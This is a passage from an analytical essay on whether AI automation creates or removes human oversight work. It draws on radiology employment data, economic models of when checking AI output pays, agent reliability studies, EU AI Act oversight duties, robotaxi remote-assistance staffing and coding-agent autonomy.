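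Oks concludes that workers usually keep their jobs when a machine takes over tasks within an existing way of doing business, but lose them when a new way of doing business makes those tasks unnecessary. I think this is too neat as a general rule, since displacement can also happen one task at a time, but Oks has identified a gap in the elasticity condition. The condition covers how much more customers would have to use branches once cash machines made them cheaper, but smartphones gave customers a reason not to use branches at all. The consultancy might likewise sell more reports as they get cheaper, until its clients start getting their answers directly from an AI system. Its overseers would then lose their work even if the firm's own agents still needed as much checking.

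### Radiologists since Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make current AI possible, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* recounts that he expected AI to replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, within five years. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that Hinton has since withdrawn the forecast, and that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did when he made it.

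National growth has been much slower. A Yale study, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, found that the number of practising radiologists in the United States rose 12 per cent, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022. Relative to population, the increase was only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people, and half of the period came before Hinton's forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which uses a different count, lists 28,700 radiologist jobs in 2025 in *Physicians and Surgeons* and projects growth of 3 per cent by 2035, the same as for all occupations.

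Pay and vacancies are better evidence of strong demand than the number of radiologists, which depends heavily on how many people hospitals train. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa puts radiologists' average income in 2025 at $520,000, more than 48 per cent above the 2015 average. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the real increase may be under 10 per cent. Mousa also reports record vacancy rates, so employers clearly want more radiologists than they can find.

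Whether AI has anything to do with this is much less clear. The Jevons explanation requires AI to have made reading scans substantially cheaper or faster, and in many hospitals it probably hasn't. Radiology accounts for 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the United States, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, but Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48 per cent of radiologists used AI. Most models detect a single condition in one type of image, and about 60 per cent of models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

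Hospitals' earlier switch from film to digital images, in the early 2000s, provides better evidence of elastic demand. Mousa reports that radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose within a year by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans. When emergency departments went digital, the median time to report an X-ray for patients who had been sent home fell from 76 hours to 38.

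Between 2000 and 2008, imaging use per insured American rose by 60 per cent. If American hospitals had made the same gains as Vancouver and every type of scan had grown by 60 per cent, total reading time would have risen by about a quarter for X-rays and fallen by about a fifth for CT. This comparison is rough, and scanners were also getting faster, but it shows why a large rise in scans doesn't necessarily mean more hours for radiologists.

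Researchers disagree about how scan volumes have changed since then. The Harvard economist David Cutler argued in 2026 that a fall in imaging had helped to limit the shortage of radiologists, citing research that showed stable or declining use between 2010 and 2016 (Radiology Business, *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*). The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a radiology research group, replied that these data were out of date, that CT and MRI use among Medicare patients had grown substantially since 2016, and that radiologists' workload had reached record levels (Gonzalez 2026, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*).

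The institute's data are more relevant to the years since Hinton's forecast. It also finds that the time between a scan and its interpretation increased dramatically over the past decade, while AI was spreading. This makes the Jevons explanation less plausible for the recent growth, because digital imaging attracted more scans partly by shortening waits.

### Other reasons radiologists kept their jobs

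There are more patients, and more of them are old. Applied Radiology's *Academic Radiologists Look for Help from AI to Meet Demands* cites projections in which population growth accounts for 73 to 88 per cent of future growth in imaging, and ageing for 12 to 27 per cent. Those shares cover all of the growth, so the projections seem to leave out any effect of cheaper scans rather than test for one. But they show how demand for radiologists could keep rising even without AI in hospitals.

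Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals that Mousa cites, staff radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on things like supervising examinations, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI had eliminated reading time and nothing else had changed, each radiologist could have handled at most 56 per cent more scans. A reader commenting on the article objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images, which would leave them more exposed to automation.

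Rules matter at least as much. Most AI tools in radiology are licensed only to assist, so a doctor has to read the scan and sign the report. The Food and Drug Administration requires much stronger evidence from developers who want their software to work alone, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace many radiologists if regulations allowed it. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* counters that AI isn't ready to replace them in any meaningful or scalable way. If Katz is even partly right, some of the demand for radiologists comes from a legal requirement for oversight, and a change in the law could remove that demand.

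Payment rules also break the link between cost and price that the elasticity condition assumes. From 2001, Medicare paid radiologists extra for mammograms they read with early diagnostic software, so automation raised the price of the service. By 2010, about 74 per cent of American mammograms involved the software. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018, after large studies had found little benefit. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes a market report by the data company MedScout, which finds that payment still determines which imaging AI spreads widely and that hospitals are buying AI to add capacity during a shortage, not to replace the people who read scans.

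### What radiologists oversee

Unlike bank tellers, some radiologists check a machine's output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, from a period when an American hospital system was introducing an AI tool. The tool moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue and highlighted the possible clot, and a radiologist made the diagnosis. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12 per cent in the second, either because they had learned when to trust the tool or because they had become less critical of it.

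The number of these scans per radiologist almost doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the total number rose by only 16 per cent. This implies that roughly 40 per cent fewer radiologists were reading them in a typical month. We can't infer that anyone lost work, because ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's job and the hospitals may have had other reasons to concentrate the scans among fewer people. But the change does suggest that a hospital can keep a doctor responsible for every diagnosis while relying on fewer doctors for that type of scan.

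Checking AI output can also add work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists, who have to work out which findings are false. This is oversight work, but there are no good figures for how many hours it takes nationally, and radiologists would have read most of these scans anyway.

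Langlotz also led a study that forecasts much larger time savings from newer tools. Morton's *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?* reports the study's estimate that AI could reduce the hours radiologists work by up to 49 per cent within five years, mainly by drafting reports and taking over some X-rays and mammograms. Job losses are still unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to the study, because the workforce is fairly static and scan volumes keep growing.

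If the 49 per cent refers to the hours needed for a given number of scans, volumes would have to almost double in five years to offset it. Applied Radiology cites forecasts of much slower growth, about 23 per cent for PET scans and 16 per cent for ultrasound over the coming decade. At the upper end of the estimate, radiologists' hours would therefore fall unless the backlog of unread scans were very large, or much cheaper and faster readings led doctors to order far more scans than those forecasts assume.

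## When a human check is worth its cost

Cheaper reports and scans can mean more output for people to check, but someone still has to decide how much to check and how carefully. Where the law leaves that decision open, a firm can choose to pay only for checks that save more than they cost. Demand for oversight then depends on how often agents fail and how much a failure costs whoever decides what to check.

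### The gain from a check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. A worker who delegates also chooses how much effort, s, to put into checking the output. If the check turns up an error, the worker discards the output and does the task by hand, which may also go wrong. The gain from checking is

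gain = (AI error rate) × (value of a corrected task) × (chance of catching the error) − (cost of checking)

Turning a failure into a success is worth the benefit of success plus the loss avoided. But the worker's second attempt succeeds only some of the time and takes effort, so

value of a corrected task = (benefit + loss) × human success rate − cost of redoing the task

In the paper's illustrative example, the benefit is 8, the loss is 6 and the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If redoing the task costs 2.5, a corrected task is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. Checking with effort s costs s and catches an error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2s), so an effort of 0.5 catches half of the errors and an effort of 1 catches only two-thirds.

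If the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time, a check with an effort of 0.5 gains

0.35 × 8 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.9

If the AI succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the same check costs 0.3 more than it returns. No amount of checking is worthwhile, because even the first bit of effort returns only 0.8 for every 1 it costs. A sensible worker therefore passes the output on unread.

Now suppose failure costs 60 instead of 6. A corrected task is worth 48.5, and the check pays again even though the AI is right 95 per cent of the time:

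0.05 × 48.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 ≈ 0.71

The table shows how much effort each check is worth, on a scale where 1 is the most a worker can do.

| AI success rate | Best checking effort if failure costs 6 | Best checking effort if failure costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.39 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 98% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

Demand for checks falls as agents become more reliable and rises with the stakes. If the error rate falls tenfold, the value of a correction has to rise tenfold to justify the same check. This is a problem for the claim that automation raises demand for oversight, since agents are getting more accurate while the stakes of most office work stay about the same. Oversight per task would stay at its current level only if firms moved agents into riskier work as the agents improved. Some firms surely will, but the amount of risky work is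 limited.

Total human work can fall even when checking the AI is worthwhile. Doing the task by hand takes the worker 2.5 units of effort. With an AI that succeeds 65 per cent of the time, the best level of checking takes 0.68 units and occasionally redoing the task adds 0.51 on average, for a total of 1.19. The firm would have to handle about twice as many tasks to need as much human effort as before.

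An average cost of failure can also mislead. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a September 2026 survey, notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. An average loss of 60 could come from 99 errors that cost 6 each and one that costs about 5,400. If the agent is right 95 per cent of the time, the expensive error turns up about once in 2,000 tasks. A firm might go months without seeing one, conclude that failures cost little and stop checking before the error for which a check is worth most.

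The model also favours checking by assuming that a checker never rejects correct output. If the checker in the high-stakes example wrongly rejected 4 per cent of the AI's correct outputs, each would cost 2.5 to redo, and a quarter of the second attempts would fail. These losses would wipe out the gain of 0.71. Once the machine is right more often than the person, a check is worth having only if the person is good at recognising errors, which is a different skill from doing the task.

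### How small differences change behaviour

Huang and colleagues prove that each worker in their model either works by hand, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks. The payoff from delegating rises linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so a worker delegates everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in ability can determine which.

For example, suppose an AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and workers are too poor at checking for it to be worthwhile. Delegating lowers the success rate from 75 to 65 per cent, a loss to the worker of 14 × 0.1 = 1.4. A worker who values the effort of doing the task by hand at slightly less than 1.4 does all of it by hand, while a slightly slower colleague, whose effort comes to just over 1.4, delegates all of it.

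Better AI can make the results worse in the same way. If the AI's success rate rises to 70 per cent, delegating costs only 0.7. A worker who does the task by hand at a cost of 1 then has a reason to delegate, and because that worker doesn't check the AI's output, success falls from 75 per cent to 70 per cent. Training workers to check can also backfire slightly, since someone who becomes just good enough at checking to justify delegating may still miss most of the errors.

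The abruptness comes partly from the straight-line assumption. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster as people delegate more, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change is smoother. In a large organisation, people would also reach their tipping points at different times. But a manager who has seen checking hold up so far still can't assume it will decline gradually.

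Workers and employers will often disagree about how much checking is enough. In the paper's example, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30 per cent of the cost of the worker's effort. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the worker does best not to check at all, while the employer wants an effort of 0.75. If the employer can see how much checking the worker does, it can close the gap by paying for checking directly. It would have to offer more than 0.2 per unit of effort before the worker did any.

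The paper applies the model to one clinician from a dataset of 324 patient cases. Of the 38 cases used, the clinician's diagnoses matched those of experts in 17 (44.7 per cent), the AI's in 14 (36.8 per cent), and the clinician's with the AI's help in 15 (39.5 per cent). The clinician also took about a third less time with the AI. From these figures, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9 per cent of the AI's errors and would have done better to work alone, but the estimate of errors caught depends on a single case. The example shows how a hospital could fill in the model from its own records, but it is a weak test of the model.

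### Accuracy has grown faster than reliability

How many outputs people have to check depends on both the error rate and whether the firm can tell which outputs are doubtful. If an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right and the firm can tell which ten are doubtful, someone checks those ten. Otherwise, they have to check all 100 to find the same errors.

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured this and other aspects of reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 simulated customer service tasks for an airline. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked each agent afterwards how confident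 it was in its answer.

One of their measures is consistency, which gives an agent a score of (2p − 1)² on a task, where p is its success rate over repeated attempts. An agent that always succeeds at 70 per cent of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of success on every task scores 0.16. Both are 70 per cent accurate, but a firm can leave the first unchecked on the tasks it can do, while it has to check the second every time.

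Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but reliability improved much less. In the keynote that AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan puts the gain at only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones, where agents have more ways to go wrong. None of the models was very consistent, and many still did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

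The results on confidence matter most for checking. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence more closely matches how often they are right. But an agent that reports 90 per cent confidence on every task, and is right on 90 per cent of them, is perfectly calibrated even though its confidence doesn't help a checker choose which tasks to check. Models got better at telling their successes from their failures on the customer service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones.

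When an agent can't identify its own likely errors, people have to check everything if the stakes are high, but may have no checking work if the stakes are low. For example, when a failure costs 6 and the agent is right 95 per cent of the time, checking every output loses money. If the agent could pick out a tenth of its outputs that contained all of the errors, half of those outputs would be wrong, and a check with an effort of 0.5 would gain 1.5 on each. Agents that could better identify their likely errors would therefore reduce checking in some jobs and make it worthwhile in others.

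The study covers two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so it may not describe agents in general. The newest models in it were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the companies have since released stronger ones. Rabanser and colleagues scored safety separately and found that the latest models broke rules much less often than earlier ones. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common.

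Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants spread widely despite their unreliability partly because a person could reject a bad suggestion before it did any harm. In the keynote, Narayanan says that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without a person. This supports the claim that human oversight is needed for general-purpose agents in high-stakes work. It also means firms can avoid hiring overseers by building a narrower tool or using the agent where mistakes do little harm.

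### When checks cost too much

So far, the worker can always get a check at a fixed price. Catalini and colleagues consider what happens to a whole economy when the people who can check are scarce. In the simplest version of their model,

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power and accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × time until the result is known / experience of the checker

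Suppose the result of a task normally takes ten hours to become clear, but an expert who earns $100 an hour has enough experience to judge it in two. The check costs $200. If the price of computing halves, the agent's work costs half as much, but the check still costs $200.

A firm automates a task if the agent costs less than a person would, and verifies the output if the check costs less than the most the firm is willing to pay for it. This gives four zones of work:

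| | Check is affordable | Check is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: agents work and people verify | Runaway risk zone: agents work and nobody verifies |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: people work and others can judge the result | Pure tacit zone: people work and the result is hard to judge |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. A task that starts in the artisan zone becomes safe to automate and creates a job for a verifier. A task that starts in the tacit zone moves into the runaway risk zone, where people lose the work of doing it without gaining the work of checking it. The model therefore supports the oversight claim only for tasks that people could already verify at a reasonable price.

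Scarcity can also raise verifiers' pay without increasing their number. More experienced experts check faster, but they may charge so much more that each check costs more. For example, if hourly pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience takes a quarter of the time but charges eight times as much per hour, so the check costs twice as much. Firms respond by checking samples or relying on automated tests. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire experts mainly where failures are expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and expect the best-paid experts to gather in a few companies that can insure the results. They also expect the supply of experts to shrink as agents take over the junior work that used to train experts.

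A firm may keep using agents that it doesn't check, because it counts only the part of the harm that it pays for. Say an agent's output is worth $400, unchecked errors do $600 of harm on average, and a $200 check would prevent all of it. A firm that paid for all of the harm would buy the check and make $200. A firm that paid for only 30 per cent would skip the check, because its share of the harm, $180, is less than the check costs. It would make $220, while other people would lose $420. This firm has no reason to hire a verifier, even though there is a shortage of verification.

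Firms themselves bear the losses from some unchecked failures. Catalini and colleagues cite Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model systematically overvalued property. Zillow had a strong incentive to pay the right prices, but errors in house prices take months to show up. Making firms pay for their mistakes may therefore do little to increase checking if they discover the mistakes too late.

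The model helps show why scarcity may not lead to hiring, but its authors don't measure either cost, so it can't be used to estimate how much work falls into each zone. It also makes human verification a bottleneck partly by definition, because once a check becomes measurable enough for a machine to do, such as a test that a program must pass, it counts as ordinary execution in the model. The authors accept that better tools for following what an agent did could lower the cost of the remaining checks. They are more sceptical of using AI to check AI, because the two systems may make the same mistakes.

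### Liability

If firms skip checks because other people bear the harm, one remedy is to make the firms liable for it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares, a case that Rabanser and colleagues cite. In Catalini and colleagues' model, such liability makes firms willing to spend more on verification, which moves some tasks out of the runaway risk zone. The incentive to check also grows with the number of agents a firm runs, because more unchecked output exposes the firm to more liability.

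But liability gives a firm a reason to reduce failures, and a human check is only one way to do that. The firm could also buy a better model, restrict what the agent can do, take out insurance or withdraw the agent. Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to start selling guaranteed outcomes and to pay if the agent gets it wrong. Customers would then have less reason to check for themselves, and the seller could spread the cost of one team of experts over many customers.

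A given level of liability also prompts less checking as agents improve. In the example from Huang and colleagues, a worker whose AI is right 95 per cent of the time starts checking once the loss from failure exceeds about 8.7. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the loss has to exceed 62. Courts would have to make failures about seven times as expensive to prompt any checking, and it is hard to see why they would, since the harm from each failure hasn't changed.

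### Legal duties of human oversight

A law that requires a person to be involved applies even when a human check isn't worth its cost. Such laws are why a doctor still signs the report on a scan that AI has read. If they spread, they could preserve demand for oversight long after agents become reliable enough that firms would otherwise stop checking. How many hours of oversight they preserve depends on what they require.

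Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes the most prominent of these duties. It covers high-risk systems, such as those for selecting job applicants or assessing credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for problems, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

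Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so one person might be able to supervise a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control. This is the only case where the article comes close to guaranteeing a fixed amount of human work per decision. The article also can't guarantee that the overseers will be good at catching errors.

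None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published nine days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new date covers the Act's sections on high-risk systems, including Article 14. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives the EU time to publish standards on how companies can comply. Those standards may affect the amount of human work more than Article 14 does. Meanwhile, organisations still have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which means some training but does not require human checks.

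A regulator could also plan from the start to reduce oversight over time. Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

If the scheme reached 10,000 patients and the weekly sample were 5 per cent, physicians would review 975 cases, fewer than one in ten. Before the scheme, they would have seen every patient. The scheme would create a new kind of oversight work but remove much more of the old work of seeing patients, unless easier access led far more people to seek treatment.

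Such a plan would follow the logic of Huang and colleagues fairly closely. It would start with acne creams, where the stakes are low, and physicians would check less as evidence of reliability built up. But even if physicians found no serious errors in 500 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about one in 170, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but for a drug with dangerous side effects the state would need either many more cases or a much slower reduction in checks.

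Governments could also require outside audits of the companies that build AI. Auditors might prevent failures that no user of an agent could have caught. But they would examine a company's models and controls rather than the work agents do, so their number wouldn't need to double when customers gave agents twice as much work. Even if six large AI companies took on 100 auditors each, that would be 600 jobs.

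## How many agents one person can oversee

Even if agents can't work without people, they may need very few of them. The overseer ratio is the number of agents or machines that one person supervises at a time. Suppose an agent works alone for 55 minutes and then needs a person for 5. It takes up a twelfth of that person's time, so one person can oversee at most 12 agents. If a better agent works alone for 115 minutes before needing the same 5 minutes of help, the limit rises to 24. The firm then needs half as many overseers for the same number of agent hours, and would have to double those hours to need as many overseers as before.

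### One check for several steps

Firms can also save a person's time by letting AI do several steps in a row before anyone checks the output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer, John Horton and three co-authors, models a job as a sequence of steps. A person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI passes its output unchecked to the next AI step. A chain is a run of AI steps in which a person checks only the last one.

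Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the three middle steps as one chain. The data scientist would then read the draft report without looking separately at the data or the analysis, so five human tasks would become three.

If the report is wrong, the AI has to repeat the whole chain. The average human time for the chain is therefore

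time to request and check the report / (q₂ × q₃ × q₄)

where each q is the AI's chance of getting that step right. The time on top of the fraction depends only on the last step, so a longer chain doesn't make each check longer. It only makes failure more likely.

As a result, AI can save time by taking over a step that a person would do faster if it were a separate task. Suppose a person needs an hour to request and check a report, and the AI gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. A chain of analysis and drafting then takes 1.23 hours of human time on average. Adding the data step raises this to 1.37 hours, about 8 minutes more. The data scientist might need 15 minutes to fetch the data by hand, or 22 minutes to get it from the AI as a separate task, both longer than the 8 minutes the step adds to the chain.

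In a longer example, an AI carries out five steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. Every check costs the same and catches every failure, and the AI repeats failed work until it passes. Checking each step takes 5/p checks on average. Checking only the final result takes an average of 1/p⁵, which is fewer once p exceeds about 0.67. A firm can also split the work into two or more chains and check the end of each. The last two columns show the arrangement that needs the fewest checks.

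| Success per step (p) | Checks if a person checks each step | Checks if a person checks only the end | Best number of checkpoints | Checks with the best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 97.7 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.6 | 8.3 | 12.9 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 0.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The best number of checkpoints falls from five to three when p passes 0.5, to two at about 0.62 and to one at about 0.75. Between those points, better AI reduces repeated work but leaves the checkpoints where they are. A firm's agents could therefore improve several times without changing anyone's job, before the next improvement leads the firm to remove half of its checkpoints.

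In some ways, the example makes long chains look better than they are. Judging a finished report may take longer than judging one step, though at p = 0.9 it would have to take more than 3.3 times as long before checking every step took less time overall. Someone reading the report may also miss a data error that someone looking at the data would have caught. And a final check cannot prevent harm that happens earlier, for example when the second step sends a payment.

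Chains can also change who oversees the AI. In another of the paper's examples, a highly skilled worker does a short, difficult step and a less skilled worker does a long, easy one. Once the AI's quality, meaning its chance of completing a task of standard difficulty, passes about 0.25, the less skilled worker hands the easy step to AI and checks the result. Nothing else changes until quality reaches about 0.77, when the firm combines both steps into one chain overseen by the less skilled worker and no longer needs the highly skilled one. This assumes that someone who can't do the difficult step can still tell whether the final output is right, which seems plausible for a program with good tests but much less so for a legal opinion.

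Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on 872 American occupations. They combined O*NET's task lists with the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues and with Anthropic's data on the tasks people use Claude for. O*NET doesn't put tasks in order, so they used a language model to arrange each occupation's tasks into a likely sequence.

The first prediction was that tasks done with AI would sit next to each other. They did so more often than in nearly all of 1,000 random reshuffles, although the average run of such tasks was only 1.45 tasks long. The second was that occupations would use AI less if the tasks open to it were scattered through the workflow. This held, but the pattern was clear only when the researchers counted tasks for which AI needs extra software. The third was that AI would be more likely to do a task if it also did the one before or after. In comparisons of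 similar tasks across occupations, each neighbouring task done by AI raised the likelihood by 4 or 5 percentage points.

These results fit the theory, but the researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and the data don't record when people checked anything. The runs are also short, averaging 1.45 tasks, so checking once per run instead of once per task would save about 31 per cent of the checks, much less than in the five-step example.

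### Robotaxis

Some of the best figures on overseer ratios come from self-driving taxis, because the companies employ people to help the cars remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other companies described this work in letters answering questions from US senator Edward Markey. In most cases, the vehicle requests help with something like an unusual road closure, the remote assistant suggests what to do, and the vehicle's own software decides whether to do it. The assistant usually doesn't drive, but Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort.

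Waymo (2026) reported that in February about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. Each assistant probably supported fewer, since some of the vehicles would have been parked. Waymo treats the exact ratio as confidential.

Seventy remote assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, the equivalent of nearly 300 full-time jobs. Waymo's cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. If a human driver completes two rides an hour, those rides would have taken 200,000 hours of driving, 17 times the hours of remote assistance. Waymo also employs mechanics, cleaners and others, but ordinary taxis need mechanics and cleaners too. The need claim holds here, and so does the oversight claim, since nobody did the remote assistants' job before there were robotaxis. But people would have to take 17 times as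 many rides for remote assistance to make up for the lost hours of driving.

Waymo needs few assistants partly because they don't watch the cars. Waymo told Markey in a letter that an assistant answers a request, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car. The car solves the vast majority of problems itself before anyone answers.

Pooling also gives large fleets an advantage. Requests arrive unevenly, so a company needs spare staff, but under a common rule in queueing theory, spare capacity has to grow only with the square root of the workload. If requests keep nine people busy on average, the company might employ twelve. With four times as many requests, it would need about 42 people rather than 48, even if the cars were no better.

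Figures from Cruise, before it closed its robotaxi business, give an idea of how much spare capacity a company might keep. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that people were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Cruise told CNBC that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At 3 per cent, one person could in theory have handled 33 cars, so the assistants were probably idle for around half of their shifts. When assistants are too busy, somebody has to wait or the company has to reduce service. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it adds staff, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer cars available.

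It is harder to find out how often people step in. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's 2026 report on their replies. Older figures are hard to compare. When it first wrote to the companies, the office cited a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements of its driving system in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The office couldn't explain the gap, but the two figures may count different things, since an operator can advise a car without its driving system disengaging.

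The companies do say their cars need less help than they used to. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially, that it expected them to keep falling and that staffing would change accordingly. Motional, which also develops robotaxis, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. Motional gave only these shares, not the number of requests. Total requests per mile would have fallen by nearly 90 per cent if those for other reasons had stayed the same, but those may have increased.

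Whether remote assistance becomes a large occupation depends on whether fleets grow faster than requests per mile fall. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo had around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September, a record for the state. Waymo hasn't published how many assistants it had at that time. If each vehicle drove as far as in February and each request took as long, the same 70 people could support the larger fleet once requests per mile had fallen by 25 to 33 per cent. After a fivefold expansion, they would have to fall by 80 per cent.

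Remote assistants can also make things worse. Markey's report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had assured Markey that its cars can reject bad suggestions.

### Coding agents

Programmers can oversee a coding agent by approving each action before the agent takes it, or by letting it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's 2026 study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* examined which approach people take with Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

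New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops and waits for the person.) Somebody who approves every action has little need to interrupt. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions to watching for trouble, although those who kept using the agent for 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

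In both groups, the agent finished more than 90 per cent of turns without an interruption, but how many agents one person can run also depends on how long turns last and how much time the person needs between them. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so a person who needs another 45 seconds to read the result and write the next instruction can keep just two agents busy. Longer turns leave time for more agents. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A person who needs five minutes after each 45-minute run can keep up to ten agents going. Reviewing the code may take much longer than five minutes, which would reduce that number.

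### Sending doubtful cases to a person

In office work, a firm can let an agent finish every case and send only the doubtful ones to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many cases a person would have to review for each of 16 AI systems on a clinical auditing task. Each system read patient records and answered questions such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. If the system's stated confidence fell below a threshold, the case went to a clinician.

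The researchers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, chose a threshold for each system using 375 cases, then tested it on another 375. They wanted the system and the clinician together to be right at least 76 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent statistical confidence. They assumed that clinicians would get 90 per cent of the cases they reviewed right. The overall success rate is then

share accepted × success rate of accepted cases + share reviewed × 0.9

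Fifteen of the 16 systems met the target, but they needed very different amounts of human work:

| System | Right without help (first 375 cases) | Cases sent to a person | Met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | Yes |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | Yes |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | Yes |
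| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | No |

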